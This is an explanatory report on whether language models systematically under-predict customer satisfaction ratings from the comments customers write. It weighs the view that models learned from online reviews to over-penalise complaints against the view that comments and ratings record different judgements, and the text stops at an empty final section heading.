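# Do language models over-penalise complaints when they predict ratings from text?

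## Language models predict lower ratings than people give

Rating prediction means estimating, from a text alone, the rating its writer gave the experience it describes. In spring 2025, a baseball fan rated a day at the ballpark 10 out of 10 (the reported rating) and explained the score in a comment. The fan wrote that everything was great except the parking, which cost $40 and was a "rip off", and that they would come again only if invited or if they won tickets. GPT-4.1, a large language model from OpenAI, received the comment without the score and estimated a 5 (the predicted rating) in all three runs.

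Businesses want such estimates because most customers never give a number. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, counted 8,880 support conversations in a month at one consumer-goods company, and only 537, about 6%, ended with a rating. A model can estimate ratings for the rest, but if it guesses low, it makes customers look unhappier than they are. Low guesses are not unusual, though few are off by five points. Complaints like the one about parking are the most obvious possible cause.

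Researchers also use "rating prediction" for a different task, which Ryu and Yanaka (2025) worked on in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*. In that task, the model uses a user's past reviews to predict how they will rate a film, book or recipe they have not yet tried. In the task this report covers, the customer has already had the experience, and the model reads the customer's own account of it.

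### Measuring the error

The signed error of a prediction is the predicted rating minus the reported rating, so it is negative when the model guesses too low (an under-prediction). The mean signed error averages these values over all customers and shows whether the model tends to guess too high or too low. The mean absolute error drops the minus signs before averaging, so it shows how far off a typical prediction is in either direction. Agreement within one point is the share of predictions within one point of the reported rating. Three fans from the baseball surveys serve as an example.

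| What the fan wrote about | Reported rating | Predicted rating | Signed error | Absolute error | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great day, but $40 for parking | 10 | 5 | −5 | 5 | no |
| A good game, nothing to complain about on the field | 9 | 8 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| 40 minutes in a concession line, hardly any of the game seen | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | yes |

The mean signed error is (−5 − 1 + 1) / 3, or about −1.67. The mean absolute error is (5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 2.33, and agreement within one point is two in three. The last two errors cancel in the mean signed error but not in the mean absolute error, so a model can have a mean signed error of zero and still be wrong about nearly everyone's rating.

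### The two baseball studies

The best evidence on comments that explain a rating comes from two April 2026 papers by the same three authors. The first, *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), used surveys that five Major League Baseball teams sent to fans after games between March 28 and June 23, 2025. Each fan rated the overall experience from 0 to 10 and then wrote a reason for the rating. The reported sample was 9,977 fans, whose comments had a median length of about 350 characters. Ratings were mostly high, with an average of 7.68. A 9 or a 10 was given by 49% of fans, and a 2 or less by 7%.

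GPT-4.1 received only one comment at a time, without the fan's score, separate marks for food or parking, or any information about the fan, the team or the result of the game. The prompt told it to estimate the rating the fan would give, as a whole number, using only evidence in the text. The model could decline if the text gave too little evidence, and did so for fewer than 0.3% of comments. The prompt deliberately included no worked examples or advice on weighing praise against complaints, in order to test what the simplest version of the method could do.

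The model matched the reported rating exactly for 36% of fans and came within one point for 67%. Its mean absolute error was 1.29 points, and its predictions were on average 0.96 points too low.

The 67% is less impressive than it sounds, because so many fans gave an 8, 9 or 10 that always guessing 9 would have come within one point for about 65% of them, going by the paper's own counts. But always guessing 9 would have produced a mean absolute error of nearly 2 points, compared with the model's 1.29, and could not have distinguished one fan from another. GPT-4.1's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the reported ratings, where 1 would be perfect, so it was good at telling happier fans from unhappier ones, though worse at placing them on the scale.

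Chance variation in the model's answers does not explain the shortfall. Hong and colleagues ran the whole exercise three times. Any two runs gave the same prediction for 87% of comments and differed by at most one point for 99.9%, and the mean signed error was −0.96 every time. This stability suggests that averaging over more runs would not help. Hong and colleagues also take it as evidence that the model is measuring something real, but a model that consistently marked complaints down too far would be just as stable. The repeat runs therefore do not show whether over-penalising complaints or something else causes the shortfall.

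The errors look quite different at different points on the scale.

| Reported rating | Number of fans | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 714 | 63% | 1.34 | +1.20 |
| 3–6 | 1,736 | 49% | 1.61 | −1.23 |
| 7–8 | 3,027 | 54% | 1.86 | −1.64 |
| 9–10 | 4,951 | 83% | 0.81 | −0.76 |

This pattern is partly due to the limits of the scale. Predictions can't go below 0 or above 10, so any wrong prediction must be too high for a fan who reported a 0 and too low for a fan who reported a 10. Even a fair but imperfect guesser would show positive errors for the lowest ratings in the table and negative errors for the highest.

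GPT-4.1's low predictions for fans who reported a 7 or 8 are harder to explain as hedging toward the survey's average of 7.68. These ratings are close to the average and leave room for error on both sides, so a model that merely hedged would have missed about equally in each direction. GPT-4.1 erred almost entirely downward, as its mean signed error of −1.64 is nearly as large as its mean absolute error of 1.86. These fans are 29% of the sample and account for about half of the net shortfall. Hong and colleagues describe them as people who had a good day and wrote about what went wrong.

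The error also varies within the bands. The mean signed error was close to zero (−0.07) among fans who reported a 3 and −1.96 among those who reported a 6, the largest shortfall at any single rating. The error then shrinks steadily, to −1.19 at 9 and −0.48 at 10. The model mainly underestimates the ratings of fans who were fairly satisfied. It underestimates delighted fans' ratings much less, and it does not make miserable fans seem more miserable than they are.

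Sorting the fans by predicted rating instead gives a check on this. If a model is well calibrated, the fans for whom it predicts a 6 will have reported ratings that average 6. In the baseball surveys they averaged 7.4, while fans with a predicted 10 had reported 9.9 on average. GPT-4.1 also labelled each comment for how clearly it pointed to a single rating, and the shortfall was much larger for comments labelled "Medium" (−1.56) than for those labelled "High" (−0.55). It labelled the parking comment, which contains both praise and a complaint, "Medium".

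In the second paper, *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) tried to shrink the gap by rewording the prompt. Among other changes, they added an instruction not to over-penalise a minor complaint. They ran the new prompt on GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5.2. The comparison covers the 9,961 fans for whom every version produced a prediction.

| Prompt | Model | Exact match | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
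|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Reworded | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| Reworded | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |
| Reworded | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |

Every version tended to predict lower ratings than fans gave. GPT-4.1-mini's predictions were too low for 70% of fans. GPT-5.2, the most advanced of the three models, had a larger shortfall than GPT-4.1 with the same prompt, so using a more capable model did not close the gap. GPT-5.2 was not run with the original prompt, so it is unclear whether the rewording helped it. The largest errors were the most likely to be too low. Even in the most accurate version, 86% of errors of two points or more were too low, as were 96% of errors of five points or more.

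### How far the baseball results reach

The second study shows that the shortfall persists after a change of prompt and of model, but it used the same surveys as the first and so adds no new fans. Both studies cover five teams in one sport over about three months, and people who fill in a survey after a ballgame probably like their team more than the average customer likes a bank or an airline. All three models came from OpenAI and date from 2025, which makes them old by the standards of late 2026. The first paper's counts are also inconsistent. It describes 9,977 fans but scores about 10,430 comments per run and compares 11,020 across the three runs. This probably matters little, since the second paper found the same −0.96 on its own, consistently defined sample.

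A more serious gap is that nobody asked people to predict ratings from the same comments. A human reader who saw only the parking comment might also have guessed a 5, or a 6, or a 9. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they made no such comparison, and say they would expect human readers to miss the reported rating too. That expectation is reasonable but untested. Without the comparison, a low prediction cannot by itself show that the model misread the comment.

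All three authors work for Dimension Labs, and they ran the predictions on that company's own software. Dimension Labs' *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, the web page that presents the first study, also advertises plans from $299 a month. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate its product's errors, so the error figures are probably reliable. The company's interpretation of them needs more caution, because it has a commercial interest in presenting the gap as useful. In *Self-coded data should be a tier above gold*, Potteiger argues that the model's figure may be more useful than the customer's own, because a wide gap between the two is a sign that a seemingly happy customer is growing restless. Neither baseball study followed fans over time to see whether those with wide gaps stopped coming.

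### Newer models and other kinds of text

GPT-5.2 appears to be the newest model publicly tested on comments in which customers explain a rating. Later studies of related tasks have mixed results.

The closest study, *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), used GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, to estimate customers' satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5 from their support conversations with an online fundraising company. The correlation between the estimates and the customers' own 3,911 ratings was 0.47, much weaker than in baseball. Customers gave an average of about 3 when the model predicted 2, and about 4.2 when it predicted 4. Their average was below the prediction only for predicted 5s, where it was 4.7.

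That resembles the baseball shortfall but is weak evidence for it. More than two-thirds of these customers gave a 5. When ratings bunch at the top like this, customers whose predictions are low because of noise will turn out happier than predicted, whether or not the model predicts too low on average. Potteiger does not report a mean signed error, which would have shown whether it does. In some of the worst misses, the model predicted too high. It predicted a 4 for one customer who stayed civil throughout a conversation about a refund, but the customer rated it 1, calling the process "too convoluted".

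The shortfall disappeared in the consumer-goods conversations. Hong and Potteiger again used GPT-4.1, the model from the first baseball study, and found a mean signed error within 0.01 of zero. The model predicted too low a rating in 176 conversations and too high a rating in 140. Hong and Potteiger read the 83 conversations where the prediction was off by two points or more, of which 44 were too low and 39 too high. The low predictions came mostly from chats that left the problem unsolved, but where the customer still gave a top rating because the agent politely handed them off to somebody who could help. The high predictions came mostly from chats with smooth, courteous replies that never did what the customer had asked.

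So the same model can predict ratings a point too low on one kind of text and show no bias in either direction on another. Any of several differences between the tasks could explain this. A support transcript includes the company's side as well as the customer's, the customer is trying to get something done rather than explain a score, and the support ratings used a five-point scale, while the baseball ratings used an eleven-point one.

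Researchers have tested the most recent models only on a less closely related task. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on predicting how satisfied people were with life, from 1 to 10. The models worked from profiles of people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Their predictions varied much less from person to person than the real answers did, which shows that models from September 2026 still have trouble using a rating scale the way people do. The study did not test how models treat complaints, because the profiles contained no comments in the person's own words.

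### Three explanations for the shortfall

Hong and colleagues concede that their surveys cannot fully determine why the predictions are too low. Three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The model may have learned to subtract too much for complaints from online reviews, where negative wording usually comes with a low score. Customers may write about whatever stood out, often something that went wrong, but rate the experience as a whole, so the comment never contained enough information to recover the rating. Or the model may interpret the complaint correctly but still choose the wrong number, because it uses the scale differently from customers or assumes a lower average rating than the actual one.

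## The view that models learned from reviews to over-penalise complaints

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of writing, so it picks up which words tend to appear with which numbers. In online reviews, people who write "rude staff" or "waited an hour" usually give few stars, and a model can learn from this to link complaints with low scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 applied this link to the baseball surveys, where many satisfied fans also complain. Their second paper presents this as a possible explanation in one passage and treats it as established in others, but they did not test it.

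This explanation requires that models learn the link between complaints and low ratings, that the link is stronger in reviews than in surveys, and that models still apply it at full strength when the prompt identifies the text as a survey answer. The evidence for the first condition is strong, but there is much less for the other two.

### How a model learns the link

In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict the next character in the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without giving it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units came to track whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write praise or complaints. This "sentiment neuron" showed that a model can learn to tell praise from complaint simply because doing so helps it predict what comes next.

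Researchers have since found something similar in large language models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) refers to work that identified "steerable sentiment directions", patterns of internal activity that track how positive a text is. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these patterns to change what the model writes. If a model judged a comment only by its position along such a direction, praise and complaints would add and subtract, and a complaint would lower the rating by as much in a glowing comment as in a neutral one. That would fit the review explanation well. But large models have many other internal features to draw on, so the existence of a sentiment direction does not show that a predicted rating depends on it alone.

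Reviews also attach a number to an opinion, which most writing doesn't do. Forum posts and news stories are full of complaints without scores, and companies keep most of their survey responses private. Reviews are therefore probably the closest match in a model's training data to the task of turning a complaint into a number. This is the best reason to expect the link between complaints and low ratings to carry over to surveys.

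There is also good reason to doubt this view. Predicting text well requires using context, and a model that can distinguish a contract from a personal letter can presumably distinguish a survey comment from a review. It might then have learned that customers complain more freely in surveys. The review explanation works only if the model saw too few scored survey comments to learn this, or if the link it learned from reviews between complaints and low ratings is strong enough to override it.

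### An invented example

Suppose that restaurant reviews mentioning a long wait average 2.6 stars and all other reviews average 4.3, a difference of 1.7 stars. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A scale from 1 to 5 spans four stars and a scale from 0 to 10 spans ten points, so one star equals 2.5 points and 1.7 stars equal 4.25 points.

Suppose that in a customer survey with a 0 to 10 scale, people who mention a long wait give ratings only 0.8 points lower than people who don't. A model that applied the whole difference from reviews would predict their ratings 3.45 points too low relative to everyone else's. A model that applied only half of it would still predict them about 1.3 points too low.

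The wait itself may lower a restaurant's ratings by much less than 1.7 stars, because that figure also depends on which reviewers mention the wait. The wait could even have no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 reviewers, everyone waited equally long and rated only the food. The 852 who liked their meal gave an average of 4.5 stars, and the 148 who disliked it gave an average of 2. Few of the satisfied reviewers mentioned the wait, but about half of the dissatisfied ones did.

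| | Liked the meal (average 4.5 stars) | Disliked the meal (average 2 stars) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the wait | 24 | 76 | 2.6 |
| Did not mention the wait | 828 | 72 | 4.3 |

The reviews that mention a wait average 1.7 stars lower than the others, although the wait did not change anyone's rating. People who disliked their meal were more likely to mention the wait.

A model that predicts review scores should treat a mention of a wait as a sign of 1.7 fewer stars, whatever the cause of that association. Its predictions go wrong when the writers are different or have a different reason to write. The baseball surveys asked both delighted and disappointed fans to explain their ratings, so satisfied fans who would never have posted a review about a concession line had a reason to mention one. If many did, a complaint in the survey would be weaker evidence of a low rating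 than the same complaint in a review.

### Complaints and star ratings in real reviews

Review scores are mostly high. In 2021 the average rating on Amazon was about 4.2 out of 5, and well over half of the reviews gave five stars. On a 0 to 10 scale, 4.2 stars correspond to 8.0, slightly above the baseball fans' average of 7.68. Learning only the average review score would therefore not lead a model to guess too low. If reviews explain the low guesses, it must be because of how far scores fall when reviewers complain.

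Positive words are a poor guide to a reviewer's opinion. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) counted words in reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, academic papers and Amazon products. Even the negative reviews contained more positive words than negative ones, partly because reviewers often negate a positive word, as in "not great" or "not clean". In negative Yelp restaurant reviews, the average sentence contained 0.389 positive words, 0.033 of them directly after a negation.

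That accounts for less than a tenth of the positive words, but reviewers also turn positive words into criticism in other ways, with phrases such as "fail to support". Aithal and Tan trained a language model called BERT to classify reviews, then used it to classify individual sentences. In negative reviews, it classified about 65% of the sentences containing positive words as negative. A model trained on these reviews could therefore learn not to treat every positive word as praise.

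In *Exploring the Relationship Between Emotionality and Product Star Ratings in Online Reviews*, Ramachandran and colleagues used regression to relate the sentiment of Amazon reviews to their star ratings. They found that negative sentiment had more influence on the rating than positive sentiment of the same strength. A model trained to predict Amazon ratings should therefore give complaints more weight than praise.

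Neither study shows that such a model would give complaints too much weight, since a heavy weight appears to be correct on Amazon. The studies also don't compare reviews with surveys. Aithal and Tan left out reviews with middling scores (3 out of 5, or 5 and 6 out of 10), which probably include many of the mixed comments most relevant to this question.

One recent result fits the review explanation poorly. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested models on 250 positive and 250 negative product reviews in French. GPT-5.4 misclassified 21 of the positive reviews but only 2 of the negative ones. Claude misclassified 16 positive and 2 negative reviews, and Gemini misclassified 14 and 2. The much smaller model mDeBERTa was about equally accurate on both kinds of review.

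These models leaned negative even on reviews, where a link between complaints and low ratings learned from reviews should be about right. Either the models exaggerate that link or something else makes them lean negative. The models only had to classify each review as positive or negative, so the results don't show how many stars they would have taken off.

### How reviews get into training data

Most training text comes from automated crawls of the web, and nobody chooses it page by page. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out that recent collections run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) with no summary of what they contain. To find out, they trained small models to sort a cleaned collection of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, with 24 categories of each. User reviews are one of the formats, and restaurants and hotels fall under two of the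 topics.

No single review site makes up much of this text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the largest source in C4, a widely used web collection, is Google's patent site. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) put that site's share at less than 0.05%, so Yelp's or Amazon's must be smaller. The mix varies between collections. *ClueWeb22* (2022) describes a crawl built around the pages that search engine users visit most, and lists Yelp among the sites that had become much more prominent over the previous decade.

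Even 0.05% of a collection of 200 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, enough for a million reviews of 100 tokens each. Reviews also appear on thousands of shops' own pages. Their share of all the text matters less than their share of the text that pairs an opinion with a score, which is probably large.

Reviews enter training a second time when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Many early instruction collections reused older research datasets, including sets of reviews. Google's 2021 FLAN collection drew on IMDb film reviews and Yelp reviews, and P3, another 2021 collection, also included Amazon reviews. In a typical exercise, the model is given a review and has to say whether it is positive or negative, or how many stars the writer gave. The star exercises train the model directly on rating prediction, with reviewers' scores as the right answers.

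Sentiment datasets that leave out the middle of the scale could make the problem worse. The standard IMDb dataset contains no reviews with a score of 5 or 6 out of 10, so a model trained on it gets few examples of writers who list several faults but are still fairly content.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how many reviews it contained or whether it included exercises like these. Even if the data were public, showing that reviews caused the low predictions would take experiments that change the training data and measure the effect.

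### What "regardless of context" means

Hong and colleagues write that training on reviews may cause a model to "over-penalize negative details regardless of context". One fan in their surveys wrote that the game was exciting and the team had won, but that a vendor had given them a "VERY unpleasant experience". The fan reported an 8, and GPT-4.1 predicted a 4. If that happened here, the model took off too many points for the vendor and made too little allowance for the exciting game and the win.

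A regression equation can express both parts of the claim. Let *complaint* be 1 if a text contains a particular complaint and 0 if it does not. Let *warmth* describe the rest of the text, from 0 for neutral to 1 for glowing. Then:

predicted rating = *a* + *b* × warmth − *c* × complaint + *d* × (warmth × complaint)

Here *a* is the rating for a neutral text without the complaint, and *b* is how much warmth raises it. The complaint penalty is the number of points a rating loses when the complaint is added and nothing else changes. It equals *c* − *d* × warmth, so in a neutral text it is *c*. The equation's last term, an interaction term, lets the penalty depend on the rest of the text. If *d* is positive, the penalty is smaller in a warm text, and if *d* is zero, it is the same in every text.

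The same equation can describe the estimates of human readers who see only the text. The over-penalty is the model's complaint penalty minus theirs:

over-penalty = (*c* for the model − *c* for human readers) + (*d* for human readers − *d* for the model) × warmth

"Over-penalises regardless of context" then means that *c* is larger for the model than for human readers and *d* is smaller. The model's *d* does not have to be zero, although the phrase literally implies that it is. In the invented figures below, *c* is 2 and *d* is 1.5 for human readers, while *c* is 2.5 and *d* is 0.5 for the model.

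| Rest of the text | Human readers' penalty | Model's penalty | Over-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Warm (0.5) | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Glowing (1) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The model's penalty falls as the text gets warmer, so the model takes some account of context. But it falls much more slowly than the human readers' penalty, and the over-penalty triples.

Written this way, the hypothesis is easy to distinguish from a general tendency to guess low. A model that rated every text one point too low would have a smaller *a* than human readers but the same *c* and *d*, so its over-penalty would be zero. It would still under-predict the ratings of happy fans, by the same amount whether or not they complained.

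Models have to be compared with human readers, because a fan may have forgiven the vendor for reasons the comment doesn't mention. Estimating *c* and *d* properly also requires pairs of texts that differ only in the complaint, because customers who complain usually differ from those who don't in other ways too.

### Human negativity bias

People also give bad things extra weight, a tendency psychologists call negativity bias. A model could have picked this up from human writing in general, not from reviews in particular. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) distinguishes several forms of the bias, two of which matter here.

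Negative potency means that a bad event has more impact than an equally large good one, so losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good. Negativity dominance means that a combination of good and bad events is more negative than the sum of its parts. For example, if losing $100 is exactly as bad for someone as winning $150 is good, negativity dominance implies that they would feel worse off after both.

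In the regression, potency would make *c* large. Dominance would make *d* negative, so that a complaint would lower the rating more in a warm text than in a neutral one. A model that had learned a strong form of dominance would predict an even lower rating for the fan with the unpleasant vendor than a model with no interaction would.

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed evidence from many areas of psychology and found in almost all of them that bad events affect people more than good ones. In one study it describes, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Many good events can still outweigh a single bad one, according to the review, which is one way a fan could give a 9 despite the parking.

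Hong and colleagues cite this review and argue that training on human writing "can only amplify" the tendency in a model. The review covers people, so it doesn't support that claim about models. A model has to exaggerate the human bias for an over-penalty to appear, because the over-penalty compares the model with human readers, who presumably have a negativity bias of their own. A model that copied their bias exactly would have the same complaint penalty as they do, and its over-penalty would be zero.

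Models may well have learned from reviews to over-penalise complaints. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases in models' output are typically stronger than in the training data or in the people who wrote it. If this held for complaints, it could produce an over-penalty even in a model that had never seen a review, so an over-penalty alone would not confirm the review explanation. Stronger evidence would be a larger over-penalty for the kinds of complaint that go with very low scores in reviews than for others that people find equally unpleasant.

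Studies of storytelling give mixed evidence on whether models share the human bias towards negative details. People who pass a story along a chain tend to preserve its negative details better than its positive ones, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* notes that many biases of this kind also appear when language models summarise the same material. But *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* had 1,068 people rate the emotions in retellings and found that those emotions stayed stable in ChatGPT's versions. It suggests this may be because ChatGPT keeps specific negative details while adding new material that balances them.

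Marks and Vollberg found a bias in the opposite direction. They had nine chat models rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people rated gains and losses about equally.

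The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, which had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It rated winning £5 at about +41 and losing £5 at about −32. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the training text may be the cause, since positive emotion words outnumber negative ones in human language. The models were answering in the first person about money, so the result does not show how they would treat a customer's complaint. But it is evidence against the assumption that training on human writing must make a model more negative than people are.

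### Harshness that reviews would not explain

Hong and colleagues' main evidence that models mark down negative text comes from a study of essay marking. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five openly available models mark nearly 40,000 student essays that human raters had already marked. All five gave lower marks than the human raters on average, on each of three sets of essays and with each of two prompts. The models were consistently much harsher than the human raters on grammar and writing conventions.

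Unlike in the baseball papers, the human raters in this study judged the same texts as the models. But the models were marking writing quality, and a link between complaints and low star ratings can hardly explain strict marks for grammar. A general tendency to mark low would fit the results at least as well. The gap between the models' marks and the humans' also depended heavily on the model and the prompt. With only a brief instruction, Llama 3.1 70B marked one set of school essays 0.39 points too low on a six-point scale, but with a full marking guide the gap shrank to 0.05.

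Some research on "negative bias" in language models concerns a different problem. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for a tendency to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the subject. *AMEL* (2026) looked for the source of a similar bias by reversing the question, so that "yes" meant rejecting a piece of code. GPT-4.1 Nano still leaned toward "no", which suggests that the bias was partly toward the word itself. A bias toward the word "no" could not directly lower a rating on a scale of 0 to 10.

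*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models' sentiment judgements of texts with human ones. The models leaned negative when they had to choose between two answers, but showed no significant lean when they rated on a continuous scale, which is closer to rating prediction. The continuous-scale estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate lean in either direction. The comparison also did not separate out warm texts that contain a complaint, where the review explanation predicts the largest errors.

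## The view that comments and ratings record different judgements

Hong and colleagues argue that a fan's rating is a "verdict" on the whole day, while the comment records whatever was "salient", meaning memorable, intense, unusual or worth acting on. On this view, a fan can honestly give a 10 and then complain about the parking, and a model that sees only the comment will predict too low a rating, however well it interprets the text.

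There is good evidence that comments leave out much of what goes into a rating. But this does not imply that predictions based on comments should be too low on average, and that gap in the argument matters more here than the details of the psychology.

### What people leave out of comments

Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, treat a survey as a kind of conversation. Speakers try to tell listeners what they need to know and skip what listeners can take for granted. People do the same when answering a survey in their own words, so they rarely mention anything that seems self-evident. They also have to think of each point unaided. A list of possible answers helps with both problems, because it reminds people of points they might not think of and shows what the researcher wants to hear about. In one comparison, people naming the important features of a job mentioned security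 13 percent less often in their own words than when they chose from a list.

For example, a fan who enjoyed the game but queued 40 minutes for food describes the queue because it is the one thing the club may not know about. The club knows that people enjoy baseball, and it already has the fan's rating.

This reasoning implies that people leave out what they expected, whether good or bad. Customers who expect bad service might write only about a pleasant surprise, and a model could then predict too high a rating from their comments. If such omissions cause the low predictions, those predictions should be typical for ballparks and other places where people expect to enjoy themselves, and less common elsewhere.

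Schwarz and Hippler compared open questions with lists of answers to the same question, not ratings with the writer's own explanation of them. Hong and colleagues, citing a 1999 review by Schwarz, argue that an open question prompts people to retrieve particular incidents, while a rating scale prompts an overall evaluation. That is plausible, but it goes beyond what the experiments on lists tested.

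Longer comments don't seem to supply what shorter ones leave out. Hong and colleagues' second paper reports that, with the original prompt, GPT-4.1's mean absolute error was 1.26 points for comments under 500 characters and 1.45 for comments of 500 to 999. The error may be higher for longer comments because fans who wrote more had more to complain about.

### How people arrive at a rating

Hong and colleagues also draw on research into how people make overall judgements. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people often consult their mood instead of adding up the good and bad points. Twenty years later, in *Mood as Information* (2003), they wrote that people implicitly ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and may mistake their current mood for a reaction to the thing they are judging.

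They had tested the idea in two experiments, published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, 61 undergraduates sat in a soundproof room, described a happy or sad event from their lives, and then rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. Those who had described a sad event gave lower ratings, unless the experimenters had told them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. In the other, interviewers phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported being less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. In both experiments, a bad mood lowered the rating only when people had no other explanation for the mood.

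For the fan in the food queue, the theory predicts that an exciting win creates a good mood, which leads to a high rating. The fan has no specific reasons to list for the mood, so little of it reaches the comment, whereas the queue is a specific irritation and easy to describe. The theory also makes the testable prediction that if two fans write the same comment about the queue, the one whose team won should give the higher rating. Hong and colleagues suggest testing whether the result and the closeness of the game help predict the model's errors, but have not done so.

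The weather result has not replicated well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points to an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with a million, neither of which showed an effect of weather on life satisfaction. The 1983 effect was also implausibly large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, compared with a gap of about 1.5 between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed. Simonsohn adds that this does not refute the theory about mood, and weather seems to have only a tiny effect on mood.

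Experiments that changed people's moods more directly have had mixed results. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* found little or no effect of mood on most answers about work, health and personality, although job satisfaction may have been an exception. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes a study in which people in a pleasant room rated their lives higher than people in an unpleasant room, but rated their housing lower.

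These results weaken the baseball argument less than they might seem to, because they concern moods with an irrelevant cause, such as rain or an unpleasant room. A fan's mood after a game comes largely from the game, so the fan can reasonably use it in rating the day. But then the argument hardly depends on the 1983 experiments, since it requires only the ordinary observation that people can enjoy a day without being able to say exactly why.

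Hong and colleagues' other main source is the peak-end rule, from work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Under this rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length or to lesser events. In a 1993 study, people preferred more pain to less when the extra pain gave the experience a better ending.

For the same fan, the rule predicts that a long queue in the fourth inning will count for little against a winning home run in the ninth, and that a 40-minute queue will be hardly worse than a 20-minute one. But it does not explain why the fan would write about the queue and not the home run, since the most intense moment of the day should also be one of the easiest to describe. Explaining that requires the further idea that people leave out what the club already knows.

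The rule also implies that a bad ending should lower the overall rating. For fans who drive, the day ends with getting out of the car park. Yet fans' ratings of the parking exit correlated at only 0.28 with their overall ratings, the lowest of the seven aspects in the survey, compared with 0.57 for staff. Perhaps the experience ends for most fans with the last out, but the rule predicts very little if researchers can choose the ending afterwards.

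### The wording of the survey question

After each fan gave a rating, the survey repeated the number and added, "Please tell us why you selected that number." Hong and colleagues think this wording strengthens their case, because the fan had just chosen the number, had forgotten nothing since, and was asked directly to explain it. If the comment still doesn't match the rating, they argue, the mismatch must come from a basic difference between describing an experience and judging it.

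The wording of the question could also have caused the mismatch. A fan who has to explain a 9 may take the question to mean "Why not a 10?" and describe only why they took off the last point. The comment and the rating would then come from the same judgement, but the comment would leave out the reasons for the other nine points.

One fan who reported a 9 began the comment with "I selected this number for one distinct reason" and described a single bad incident. GPT-4.1 predicted a 2. To a reader who knows the rating, the comment seems to explain why the fan took off a point, but without the rating it could just as easily explain a 1.

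GPT-4.1 was at a further disadvantage because both prompts described the comments as "open-ended feedback" and did not mention that fans were explaining a rating they had just given. Adding that fact to the prompt would be an easy way to test how much the wording matters, but neither baseball study did so.

If fans explain only why they took points off, their comments should be most misleading for good but imperfect ratings and least misleading for a 10, where there is nothing to explain. Consistent with this, the average amount by which predictions fall short of the actual ratings shrinks steadily from 7 to 10. But this is weak evidence, because a model that over-penalised complaints would show much the same pattern if fans who gave a 7 complained more than fans who gave a 10.

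Some comments don't fit the ratings given with them. The fan who called the $40 parking a "rip off" gave a 10, so the complaint can't explain a lost point. Another fan wrote of being accused of stealing and threatened by security, said the club had "lost a fan for life", and gave a 9. GPT-4.1 predicted a 1, as most people probably would. A third fan praised the game and the handling of a rain delay, complained only about not hearing back on free tickets, and gave a 1. Hong and colleagues treat such cases as real differences between what fans wrote and what they concluded. At least a few may be mistakes by fans who pressed the wrong number or read the scale backwards.

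The example Hong and colleagues use to show two judgements in one comment also has problems. A fan whose team had lost to the Athletics wrote "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2", and reported a 10. GPT-4.1 predicted a 2. Hong and colleagues interpret the 10 as the fan's lasting attachment to going to games, but a longer excerpt in their second paper suggests that the fan gave the 10 because of the friends they were with. The survey question was also about that exact game, so predicting a 2 was not unreasonable.

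More importantly, the comment included the reported rating, so the error was not due to a lack of information. The model had to choose between two numbers and chose the wrong one. The second paper also lists a prediction of 2, although its reworded prompt told the model to put an explicit overall verdict first.

### Evidence from human coders and online reviews

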